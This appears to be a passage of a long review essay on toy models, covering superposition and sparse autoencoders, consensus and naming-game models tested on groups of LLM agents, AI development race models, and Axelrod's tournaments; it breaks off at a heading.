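The fourth step is to check that the equations produce the phenomenon. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus half the level of the other. A child with limits of 9 and 3 then reaches levels of 14 and 10, because 14 = 9 + 10/2 and 10 = 3 + 14/2. A child with limits of 3 and 3 reaches only 6 and 6. The first child ends up better at both abilities, even though the children have the same limit for the second. If the two limits vary equally and independently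 across a population, the abilities have a correlation of 0.8, even though the model contains no general intelligence. The model had to be changed several times to explain the other phenomena, such as the clustering of test scores. In the fifth step, the theorist judges the theory as a whole, including whether its principles are plausible and reasonably few.

The first step is already a problem for agent collectives, because there are few well-established facts about large groups of AI agents. Borsboom and colleagues warn that building theories of phenomena that may not be real wastes effort. For example, a theory of why agents herd only in large groups would be premature, because the OASIS result may only reflect how many comments there were to measure.

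Van Rooij and Baggio worry less about this, because they think the main things to explain are capacities we already know about without experiments. They compare building theories out of collected effects to writing a novel by collecting sentences from random strings of letters. Their view seems partly right for AI agents. We know without experiments that agents can pass on warnings or agree on a plan, so it is reasonable to start theorizing about how. But people have been familiar with human capacities for thousands of years, while some capacities of agent collectives presumably haven't shown up yet. Van Rooij and Baggio also hold that theoretical checks and experiments should always alternate, so even they are not asking for a long period of theory without experiments.

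### Scientists who choose experiments at random

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, uses a simulation to argue against letting theory guide experiments. (Zollman is the philosopher whose model showed that more communication can leave a group with worse beliefs.) In the simulation, groups of artificial scientists try to learn about an artificial world. Each observation consists of 20 or 100 measurements, and the observations fall into 2, 10 or 30 overlapping clusters. To run an experiment, a scientist fixes the value of one measurement and observes the rest. A scientist's theory is a small neural network that compresses observations and then reconstructs them, and a better theory has a smaller reconstruction error. The scientists also share data or theories with each other.

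Dubova and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next experiment. A simulated scientist could look near observations that its theory explained well (confirmation), near those that it explained badly (falsification), or near those on which its theory and a colleague's disagreed. It could also seek observations unlike any it had collected, or choose at random. The researchers ran 9,060 simulations, varying the size of the groups, the complexity of the world and the way the scientists communicated. The table gives the average difference in error between scientists using each strategy and those who chose at random, in the model's own units.

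| How the scientist chooses experiments | Error on data the group collected | Error on the world as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 433 lower | 1,228 higher |
| Disagreement | 405 lower | 667 higher |
| Falsification | 276 lower | 657 higher |
| Novelty | 158 higher | 262 higher |

Scientists who let their theories choose the experiments ended up with theories that fitted their own data well but the world badly. Their observations were less varied and so easier to explain, and they could not see the problem from their data. Starting them with theories trained on up to 100 random observations each did not help. A little randomness was not enough to prevent the problem either, since every scientist with a strategy began with ten random observations and made a tenth of its later choices at random.

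This is evidence against letting theory choose the experiments, but not against making theories early. The simulation never compares early theory with late theory, because all the simulated scientists build theories in the same way and none of them works out what a theory implies before collecting data. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one function of theories. Another is to decide what to measure, which the model fixes in advance.

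Their result does weaken one of van Rooij and Baggio's reasons for early theory, which is that it steers experiments towards the effects most likely to matter. It also weakens the case for testing gossip only in groups near the predicted limit. If agents start to cheat in groups of 500 for a reason the algebra leaves out, those tests will miss it.

The simulation is itself a very simple model, which Dubova and colleagues call minimal. Anyone who uses it against theory-makers has to accept that simple models can teach us about the world, and people who trust such models can't dismiss it for being simple. Like Schelling's board, it gives how-possibly understanding. It shows that choosing experiments by theory can mislead a whole community without anyone noticing, which refutes the claim that choosing them this way always helps.

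How far the result extends to real research depends on its assumptions, especially about how to score a theory. In the model, a theory scores well if it accounts for the whole world, and random choice helps by providing data that are both varied and representative. A researcher may want something narrower, such as the group size at which cheating starts. If there is a single such size between 1 and 1,000, and every test gives a clear answer, testing the middle of the remaining range each time will find it in ten tests, whereas ten sizes chosen at random would typically leave about 180 candidates. But if cheating starts, stops and starts again, the halving method still produces one precise number, with no sign that anything is wrong. Dubova and colleagues similarly acknowledge that targeted sampling can be faster when the researcher already knows the structure of the problem, but can badly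 mislead when the researcher is wrong about it.

The automated psychologists provide some evidence for looking for experiments on which rival theories disagree, a strategy that did poorly in the simulation. Both systems use it. Jagadish and colleagues tested theirs on simulated participants who followed a known rule. Without noise, the better of its two final theories came very close to the standard rules, even on problems from a separate study. It had more trouble with some odder rules, and for two of them it needed 20 cycles instead of five. So choosing experiments by theory can work when people have already narrowed down the task and the possible experiments. Nobody has done this for a large simulation of AI agents, so it would be sensible to set aside a good share of the runs, probably more than a tenth, for randomly chosen conditions.

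### Models that never meet evidence

In *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, Edmonds (2010) raises a different worry, that theories may never be tested. He calls models without a grounding in evidence "floating models", and compares a field of modellers to a population under natural selection, because modellers copy and vary each other's models and some versions catch on. The field will gradually learn something if models catch on because they fit observations, but if they spread because they are fun to play with, it will end up with fun models instead.

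Edmonds thinks this happens easily because modellers often model their own idea of a process and then forget that the idea isn't the process. Learning about the world from a model means translating observations into the model, working out what follows, and translating the result back into something observable. Solvable equations make the middle step more reliable, but they often require assumptions that hold nowhere, which weakens both translations. Edmonds allows that simple models can train their users' intuitions, but he counts this as personal knowledge, not science. He expects useful models to be complex and specific to one setting, which would favour starting with detailed simulations.

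He seems right about the danger, and "theory first" does give people an excuse to put off testing. But his argument is against theories that nobody tests, and an early theory can still be tested. The gossip model can go through all three stages, with refusal trials at one end and a count of cheating at the other. It would become the kind of theory he objects to if researchers spent years adding forgetful victims and lying witnesses to the algebra without running the trials. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before they run a simulation, which result would lead them to give up the theory.

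I think Edmonds also goes too far in dismissing intuition, because in AI research one simple model set the direction for several years of work on large models.

### Superposition

The model concerns the inner workings of a single neural network. Individual neurons in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied the possibility that this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French.

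A network could store two features in a single number with few errors if both features are rare. Suppose each feature is either zero or positive, and the network stores only the first minus the second. It decodes 0.7 as the first feature at 0.7 and the second at zero, and −0.7 as the reverse. This works perfectly unless both features are present at once. If the features occur independently and each is present half the time, both are present in 25% of cases. If each is present 5% of the time, both are present in only 0.25% of cases.

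Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarer, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and when they were rarer still, it kept all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that large networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. If so, researchers should stop studying single neurons and look for a much larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at any moment.

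This suggestion shaped a lot of later work. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns such a list, to break down 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every response.

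Researchers hoped these lists would show what a model was representing and so help people make it safe, but later results were disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and gave the work a lower priority. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same data from a language model, changing only the random starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. This makes it hard to regard such a list as the model's own. The methods still have uses. Anthropic, for instance, drew on such features when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release.

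The original result still stands, since a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and there is decent evidence that language models do. The problem is getting from that result to a method for recovering the features. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy model, so they could check what the network did with them. Nobody has a list of the features in a commercial language model, so researchers often had to judge a feature by whether it made sense to them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues returned to artificial data with known features. The autoencoders reconstructed most of the data but recovered only about a tenth of the features. On a real language model, autoencoders with partly random features scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

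## A worked example: when a group of AI agents reaches agreement

Researchers have taken at least one toy model of AI agents from algebra to measurements on language models. In this model, a group with no leader has to settle on one of two equally good options, such as two names for a shared folder. Each agent sees what the others currently prefer and then chooses. The model is meant to show whether the group will agree and how that depends on the number of agents.

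### The majority-following model

Each of N agents holds one of two opinions, written +1 and −1. The average opinion, m, is the number of agents at +1 minus the number at −1, divided by N. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, and 1 or −1 when the group is unanimous. If 60 of 100 agents are at +1, m is 0.2.

At each step, one randomly chosen agent looks at m and chooses its opinion again, picking +1 with probability (1 + tanh(bm))/2. The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It hardly changes small numbers (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997) but flattens out for larger ones (tanh(2) is 0.964). The number b measures how strongly agents follow the majority. An agent picks either opinion with equal probability if b is 0, and almost always joins the majority, however slim, if b is very large.

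In the group with 60 agents at +1, an agent with b = 2 picks +1 with probability 69%. That is more than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. With b = 0.8 the probability is only 58%, so the majority tends to shrink.

To find where this stops, note that an agent that picks +1 with probability P has an expected opinion of P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, which here equals tanh(bm). The agent that chooses had an expected opinion of m before, because it was picked at random. So m tends to rise when tanh(bm) is greater than m and to fall when it is smaller. The group can settle only where

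m = tanh(bm).

An even split, m = 0, always solves this equation, because there is no majority to follow. For any positive m, tanh(bm) is smaller than bm. If b is at most 1, bm is no larger than m, so tanh(bm) is smaller than m and the majority shrinks to zero. By symmetry, a majority with negative m also shrinks to zero, so m = 0 is the only solution when b is at most 1.

If b is greater than 1, tanh(bm) is larger than m when m is small, so a slight majority for either opinion grows. It stops growing when tanh(bm) equals m, which happens at some m below 1 because tanh never reaches 1. For b = 1.2, m settles at about 0.66, with 83% of agents holding the same opinion. For b = 2, it settles at about 0.96, with 98% in agreement.

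Physicists call this the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet. It is a mean-field model, which means each agent responds to the average of the whole population. Its observable, the group-level quantity that a study measures, is m. Its control parameter, which determines the kind of group behaviour that appears, is b. When agents have only a weak tendency to follow the majority, with b below 1, no lasting majority forms. We could not have predicted this from the verbal theory that agents tend to follow the majority.

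### Agreement by chance

The equation is exact only for an infinitely large group. A small group can reach agreement by chance even if b is below 1. Suppose ten agents with b = 0.8 start with five on each side. On average, they first become unanimous after about 129 choices, or 13 per agent, and about half of such groups do so within 100 choices. Fifty agents with the same b would need about 12 million choices on average.

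Over a long run, the ten agents would be unanimous only about 7% of the time. But an experimenter who stops each run at the first unanimous vote would never see this, and could easily conclude that these agents reach consensus. So agreement among ten LLM agents is weak evidence that b is above 1, and a poor basis for predicting what fifty would do. It is better to measure b directly, by presenting an agent with groups that are split in different ways and counting its choices.

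Large groups have the opposite problem, because a few agents keep dissenting even when b is well above 1. For large b, the share of dissenters is about e^(−2b), which is 1.8% for b = 2. That is less than one agent in a group of 50, but 18 in a group of 1,000. A group reaches unanimity easily only if the expected number of dissenters is below about one, which requires b to exceed half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

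### Measuring b in language models

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured b in ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each agent received a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the opinion each supported, which was either the letter k or the letter z. The agent had to reply with the letter it chose to support, and the prompt gave it no reason to prefer either letter or to agree with anyone. Agents had no memory of earlier choices. Because language models are often biased toward one label, the researchers repeatedly swapped the two letters at random to cancel out the bias.

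In groups of 50, the choices of nine of the ten models followed the tanh curve well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went somewhat against small majorities. Whole groups behaved much as the toy model predicts. In 20 runs for each model, groups of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents always became unanimous, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents moved towards agreement but didn't become unanimous within the limit of ten choices per agent.

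The equation treats b as a constant, but for most of the models b fell as the group grew, while the value of b needed for easy unanimity rises with group size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the group size at which the two values are equal, beyond which agreement takes impractically long. The last column of the table below follows from the logarithm rule.

| Model | Largest group that agrees easily | b at that size |
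|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | About 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 | Above 3.5 at 1,000 agents |

The limit rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare it with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 personal relationships. The comparison seems loose, since maintaining 200 relationships is very different from reading a list of 200 letters and choosing one.

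The wording of the prompt also mattered. Five prompts made roughly the same request, but tanh did not describe Llama 3 70B's response well for two of them. The most advanced models varied less with the wording. A value of b therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and a researcher who changes the prompt should measure b again.

### What newer models do

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models, some of them much newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every group size, and DeepSeek's b stayed at about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, b still declined as the group grew.

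Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents, which is roughly the size at which b falls to 1 and no majority lasts. The earlier study's limit of 80 is the size at which unanimity becomes impractical, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Itkin finds no limit for DeepSeek, but this also refers to whether a majority lasts, so huge DeepSeek groups could still have dissenters. With b = 1.9, the equation predicts that nearly 3% of agents dissent, or about 270 in a group of 10,000.

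He also tested why b declines. When he added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared, and he concluded that the limit comes from reading a long list. Some evidence counts against this explanation. De Marzo and colleagues had asked models to name the most frequent letter in a list, and most did about as well with 501 letters as with 51. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which barely followed majorities, was better at this than GPT-4o on the longest lists. Itkin ran his own version of the test and also found no decline for GPT-4o. It seems that models can find the majority when asked to, but use it less reliably when asked for their own opinion. Whichever explanation is right, engineers who want a large group to agree can apparently help some models a great deal by adding one sentence with these counts to the prompt.

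The letters k and z were chosen because models have little preference between them. The equation needs another term for real opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Nearly all the responses fitted tanh(b(m + h)), where h is the model's bias towards one opinion in the pair. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts the same equation to agents that debate.

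With the extra term, the model also predicts that a group can get stuck on the opinion its members like less. Suppose b is 2 and h is 0.2. Faced with an even split, an agent picks its favoured opinion 69% of the time. But if everyone starts on the other opinion, the pull of the majority outweighs the bias, and about 94% of the group stays there. If h is 0.3, the bias is strong enough to make the group change sides. For b = 2, the threshold is h ≈ 0.27.

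De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 opinion pairs for each model and ten runs for each pair. The calculated boundary separated the pairs for which groups stayed stuck from those for which they recovered. This is good evidence for the theory, because b and h came from the choices of individual agents, while the prediction was about whole groups. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were on the risky side of the boundary, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a Gemma group of 50, and the group changed sides. It did not change back after the stubborn agents were removed.

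The results so far apply to agents that choose between two options and can see everyone. Wu and Xiao found that when rule-based agents on a ring see only their neighbours, groups of about 30 or more get stuck in separate camps. A harder task can also prevent agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), LLM agents proposed numbers, justified them to one another and voted on when to stop. The agents had no stake in which number won, yet they often failed to reach a valid agreement, especially in larger groups. The majority-following model does not cover how agents recognise that they have finished.

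### The naming game

In many collectives no agent can see the whole group. The naming game is a toy model of how a convention can spread through such a group by conversations between pairs. In its simplest form, each agent keeps a list of words for some object, and the following steps repeat:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
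3. If the hearer has that word on its list, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

Suppose Ann knows only the word Q, and Bob and Cat know only M. Ann says Q to Bob, who now knows both words. If Cat then says M to Bob, he deletes Q and knows only M again. If Ann says Q to him again before Cat speaks, he deletes M and knows only Q. A word that more agents know succeeds more often, and every success removes its rivals, so eventually all the agents use the same word. If the rules treat two words alike, each has an even chance of winning.

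A committed minority is a set of agents that always say a new word and never change. They turn users of the old word into agents who know both words, while the remaining users of the old word turn those agents back. In calculations for two words and a very large population, if 5% of agents are committed, the population settles with about 89% still using only the old word. If 10% are committed, there is no such stable mix, and everyone adopts the new word. The threshold is about 9.8%. Other versions of the game give thresholds of up to 40%, and an experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

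### LLM agents as players

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a version of this game with LLM agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each encounter, two agents picked a letter at the same time from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its last five encounters. The prompt did not tell it that it belonged to a group, so it had no reason to aim for a shared convention.

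Conventions emerged anyway. Groups of 24 Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on a single letter within 15 population rounds (a unit of time that scales with group size), and Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also converged, in about as many rounds. The researchers ran the simple naming game 10,000 times for comparison, and it reproduced the way successful encounters became more common.

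The simple game did not predict which letter would win. The researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and checked that an agent with no memory picked each about equally often. The simple game then implies that about 20 of 40 groups should settle on each letter. All 40 Llama 3 groups settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 groups. The Llama 2 groups split 36 to 4. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups split 26 to 14, which is only weak evidence of a bias, because 40 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

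The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. The bias appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q 45% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters, so that the agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. The two percentages would have been the same if the agent treated the letters alike. Testing agents one at a time with empty memories would miss this bias.

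The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention also varied widely. In the table, "strong" refers to M, the letter that groups tended to settle on, and "weak" refers to Q.

| Model | Group size | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
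| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. The simple game's threshold of 9.8% would be about three agents in 24 or five in 48, whichever letter came first. That threshold is close to the result for Llama 3 and the strong letter, but far from the result for Llama 2.

The figures are less precise than they appear in the table. Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory than the others, and each of their figures comes from only three runs. For the other models, a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 rounds. In the equations, a minority just above the threshold can take much longer to win, so some of the measured thresholds may be too high.

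Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that behaviour like this looks the same as data leakage, since the models may have seen the naming game in their training data and be repeating what they learned. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) agrees that contamination is an important problem but denies that it explains the results. Leakage could plausibly explain why agents copy a partner after a failure, which is most of what a group needs to converge. It is a less likely source of the bias, which also appeared when random strings of characters replaced the letters.

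### Where the simple models succeeded and failed

The general predictions did well. Most of the language models tested follow majorities along the predicted curve, pairs of agents can create a convention that nobody planned, and a large enough minority can usually overturn it. Chance also played much the role expected. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the naming game with groups of many sizes. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", "African" won in 63% of the smallest groups shown, rising to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. For some models and word pairs the result was certain with two agents, and for others only with about 10,000.

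The simple naming game failed mainly because it treats all words alike and assumes that all agents follow the same fixed rule. Adding each language model's initial preference was not enough to fix it. Flint and colleagues found that the resulting predictions were closest for Microsoft's Phi-4, but even those were far off for five of eleven word pairs. The simple game also implies that every group eventually agrees, but large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

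Averaging over the population seems to have caused less trouble than the assumed rule. Flint and colleagues replaced the rule with probabilities measured from each language model for every possible memory. Equations based on these probabilities predicted what large simulated groups would do, including the groups that never settled. The large groups used the same stored probabilities instead of live models, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with live models. However, the method closely matched live models where the researchers compared them. *Indirect tipping* (2026) similarly found that the critical minority approaches the mean-field prediction as the population grows.

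The size of the critical minority also depends on who talks to whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on a network in which a few had many more connections than the rest. Committed agents typically needed to make up 16% of the population when scattered at random, 35% when placed in the least connected positions, and only 3% when placed in the best connected ones.

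So the equations had to assume how an individual agent responds to what it sees and remembers, and the language model supplied that response. In the majority-following model, one or two numbers describe the response, and a reader can work out what happens if they change. In the naming game with two words and a memory of five encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories, each with its own probability. This longer description predicts much more about a particular language model, but nobody could tell from reading it why "African" wins.

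## Separating a model's lesson from its assumptions

The simple naming game treated all words alike, and the predictions that depended on this assumption failed. Researchers can use robustness analysis to learn in advance which of a model's results depend on which assumptions. They change the assumptions one at a time and check which results still hold. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) traces the idea to the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 wanted a way to judge models when no background theory supplies solvable equations. *Grounds for trust* (2019) describes two steps, following the philosopher Michael Weisberg. Researchers first look for a result that several similar but distinct models share, and then for the structure in those models that produces it.

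### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of developers to build the first very powerful AI. The same algebra would also fit AI agents that can finish sooner by skipping checks.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

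Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − D.

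The laggard gains by overtaking if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is greater than D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The laggard then gets 0.2 whether or not it cuts its safety to overtake, so it has no reason to try.

### Changing the assumptions

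Nobody has measured how much speed a team loses for each unit of safety, and the one-for-one rate is arbitrary. If a team loses only half as much speed, the laggard must give up twice as much safety to make up the same gap. The leader can then choose s = 2D/e = 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A larger lead still makes the race safer.

The cost might also rise with the square of s, so that each further precaution adds more to the cost than the one before. The same reasoning then gives s = √(D/(e(2 − e))), which is about 0.52 in the example.

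A more basic change is to let luck affect who wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) gave the team with the lower score some chance of winning. That chance depends on the gap between the scores and on a number m, the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, their model approaches the original one.

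In the original model, equal teams undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. When luck also affects who wins, they stop before that point. If one team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the team gains mxes/4. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut makes success less likely, which lowers its expected payoff by x/2. The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/(me). With e = 0.5 and m = 10, both teams choose a safety level of 0.4.

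The table shows the probability of disaster in each version, with e = 0.5.

| Version | No lead | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Safety costs half as much speed | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Cost rises with the square of safety | 100% | 48% | 27% |
| Luck matters (m = 10) | 60% | 51% | 29% |

A larger lead reduces the danger in all four versions. In the first three, this is because a laggard further behind has to give up more safety to overtake, so the leader can be more cautious before overtaking becomes attractive. This holds regardless of how much safety slows a team, as long as more safety always means less speed. But the percentages change with every version. Disaster is certain between equal teams only if the model leaves out luck, so anyone who repeats that result has to argue that luck hardly matters.

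### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. They then compared three cases, in which teams know no capabilities at all, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

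| Setting | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row fits the claim in Armstrong and colleagues' abstract that the danger increases the more teams know. The second row doesn't, because there the race is safer when each team knows its rival's capability as well as its own than when it knows only its own. They mention this exception in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Throughout their model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

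If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks, so the worst case is a race in which every team is weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the worst case is a close race. When μ is large, a race between only weak teams is less likely than one in which the best two are close in capability.

Adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster. With e = 0.5, μ = 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%, mainly because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from 0.33 to 0.17. But if teams know only their own capabilities and μ is 5, the same change lowers the probability from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

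### What later race models keep

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, so that result still holds when luck is added. Whether it is safer for teams to know everything or only their own capability depends on m. In their main example, with strong enmity, knowing everything was more dangerous when m was above about 6 and safer below that. They explain that when luck matters a lot, cutting corners no longer guarantees victory in a close race, so both teams quickly become more careful.

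The model's builders illustrate this with cases from history. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits a model in which a state that thinks it is behind takes risks, but the builders chose it to illustrate their model, so it is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

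A larger lead is safer in every version of the model in the first table, but not in all race models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Presumably a bitter rival that is far behind has little to lose from deploying something dangerous. A policy adviser who relied on the first table would have missed this, because all four versions of the model end the race in a single step.

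Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, started from quite different assumptions. Their teams copy whichever teams are doing well instead of calculating a best choice. A careless team moves v times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. If the race is short and only the final prize matters, the payoffs per round are 1/2 each for two careful teams, (1 − p)v/2 each for two careless teams, and, when a careless team meets a careful one, (1 − p)v for the careless team and nothing for the careful one.

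It follows that when p is greater than 1 − 1/v, teams do better if all of them are careful. But carefulness spreads by imitation only if it does better on average against a mixture of careful and careless teams, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams become careless even though all of them would be better off careful. Below 33%, the teams are all better off careless, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm. That conclusion is based only on outcomes for the teams in the race, so it wouldn't apply to a disaster that mostly hurts other people.

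Their model has no leader and laggard, so it cannot test the claim about leads. It does support the claim about numbers. With more teams, a careless one is more likely to win, so carelessness prevails over a wider range of risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a third model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. It also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. So secrecy may reduce corner-cutting in a single race but make it harder for rivals to slow down together.

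### Axelrod's tournaments

With a setback risk of 60% and v = 1.5, a careless team in Han's race gets 0.6 against a careful team, which gets 0. Two careful teams get 0.5 each, and two careless teams get 0.3 each. These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a repeated version of this game for one of the best-known toy models in social science.

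Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the game against each other. In each round, two players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. The first tournament had 14 entries, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that each match lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, whose authors didn't know how long the matches would be. Tit for Tat won again, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was simple, never defected first, retaliated, forgave, and didn't try to do better than its opponent.

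Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for Tat won 63% of the time. A more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen, which also mostly copied its opponent but had ways to escape cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod held the tournament only once, so there was a fair chance that a different entry would have won.

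The result also depended on players never making mistakes. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can restore cooperation or, just as easily, lead to mutual defection. Over a very long match with rare accidents, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25 points. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed, the share of cooperative moves in the tournament fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's entry finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat.

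Tit for Tat's success also depended on its opponents. Many people had designed their entries for the second tournament to do well against players like Tit for Tat, which made the field unusually favorable to it. Adding one to four newer strategies to the original field made little difference, and Tit for Tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. But in a tournament of 272 strategies, most of them newer, it didn't finish in the top 16. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by machine learning, and these cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker players.

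The advice to retaliate and to forgive held up best under these changes. Never defecting first is still good advice when matches are long or there are no mistakes. The advice to be simple and not to compete with one's opponent held up worst. Knight and colleagues now recommend being "a little envious" and say it is fine to be clever.

### Language models as players

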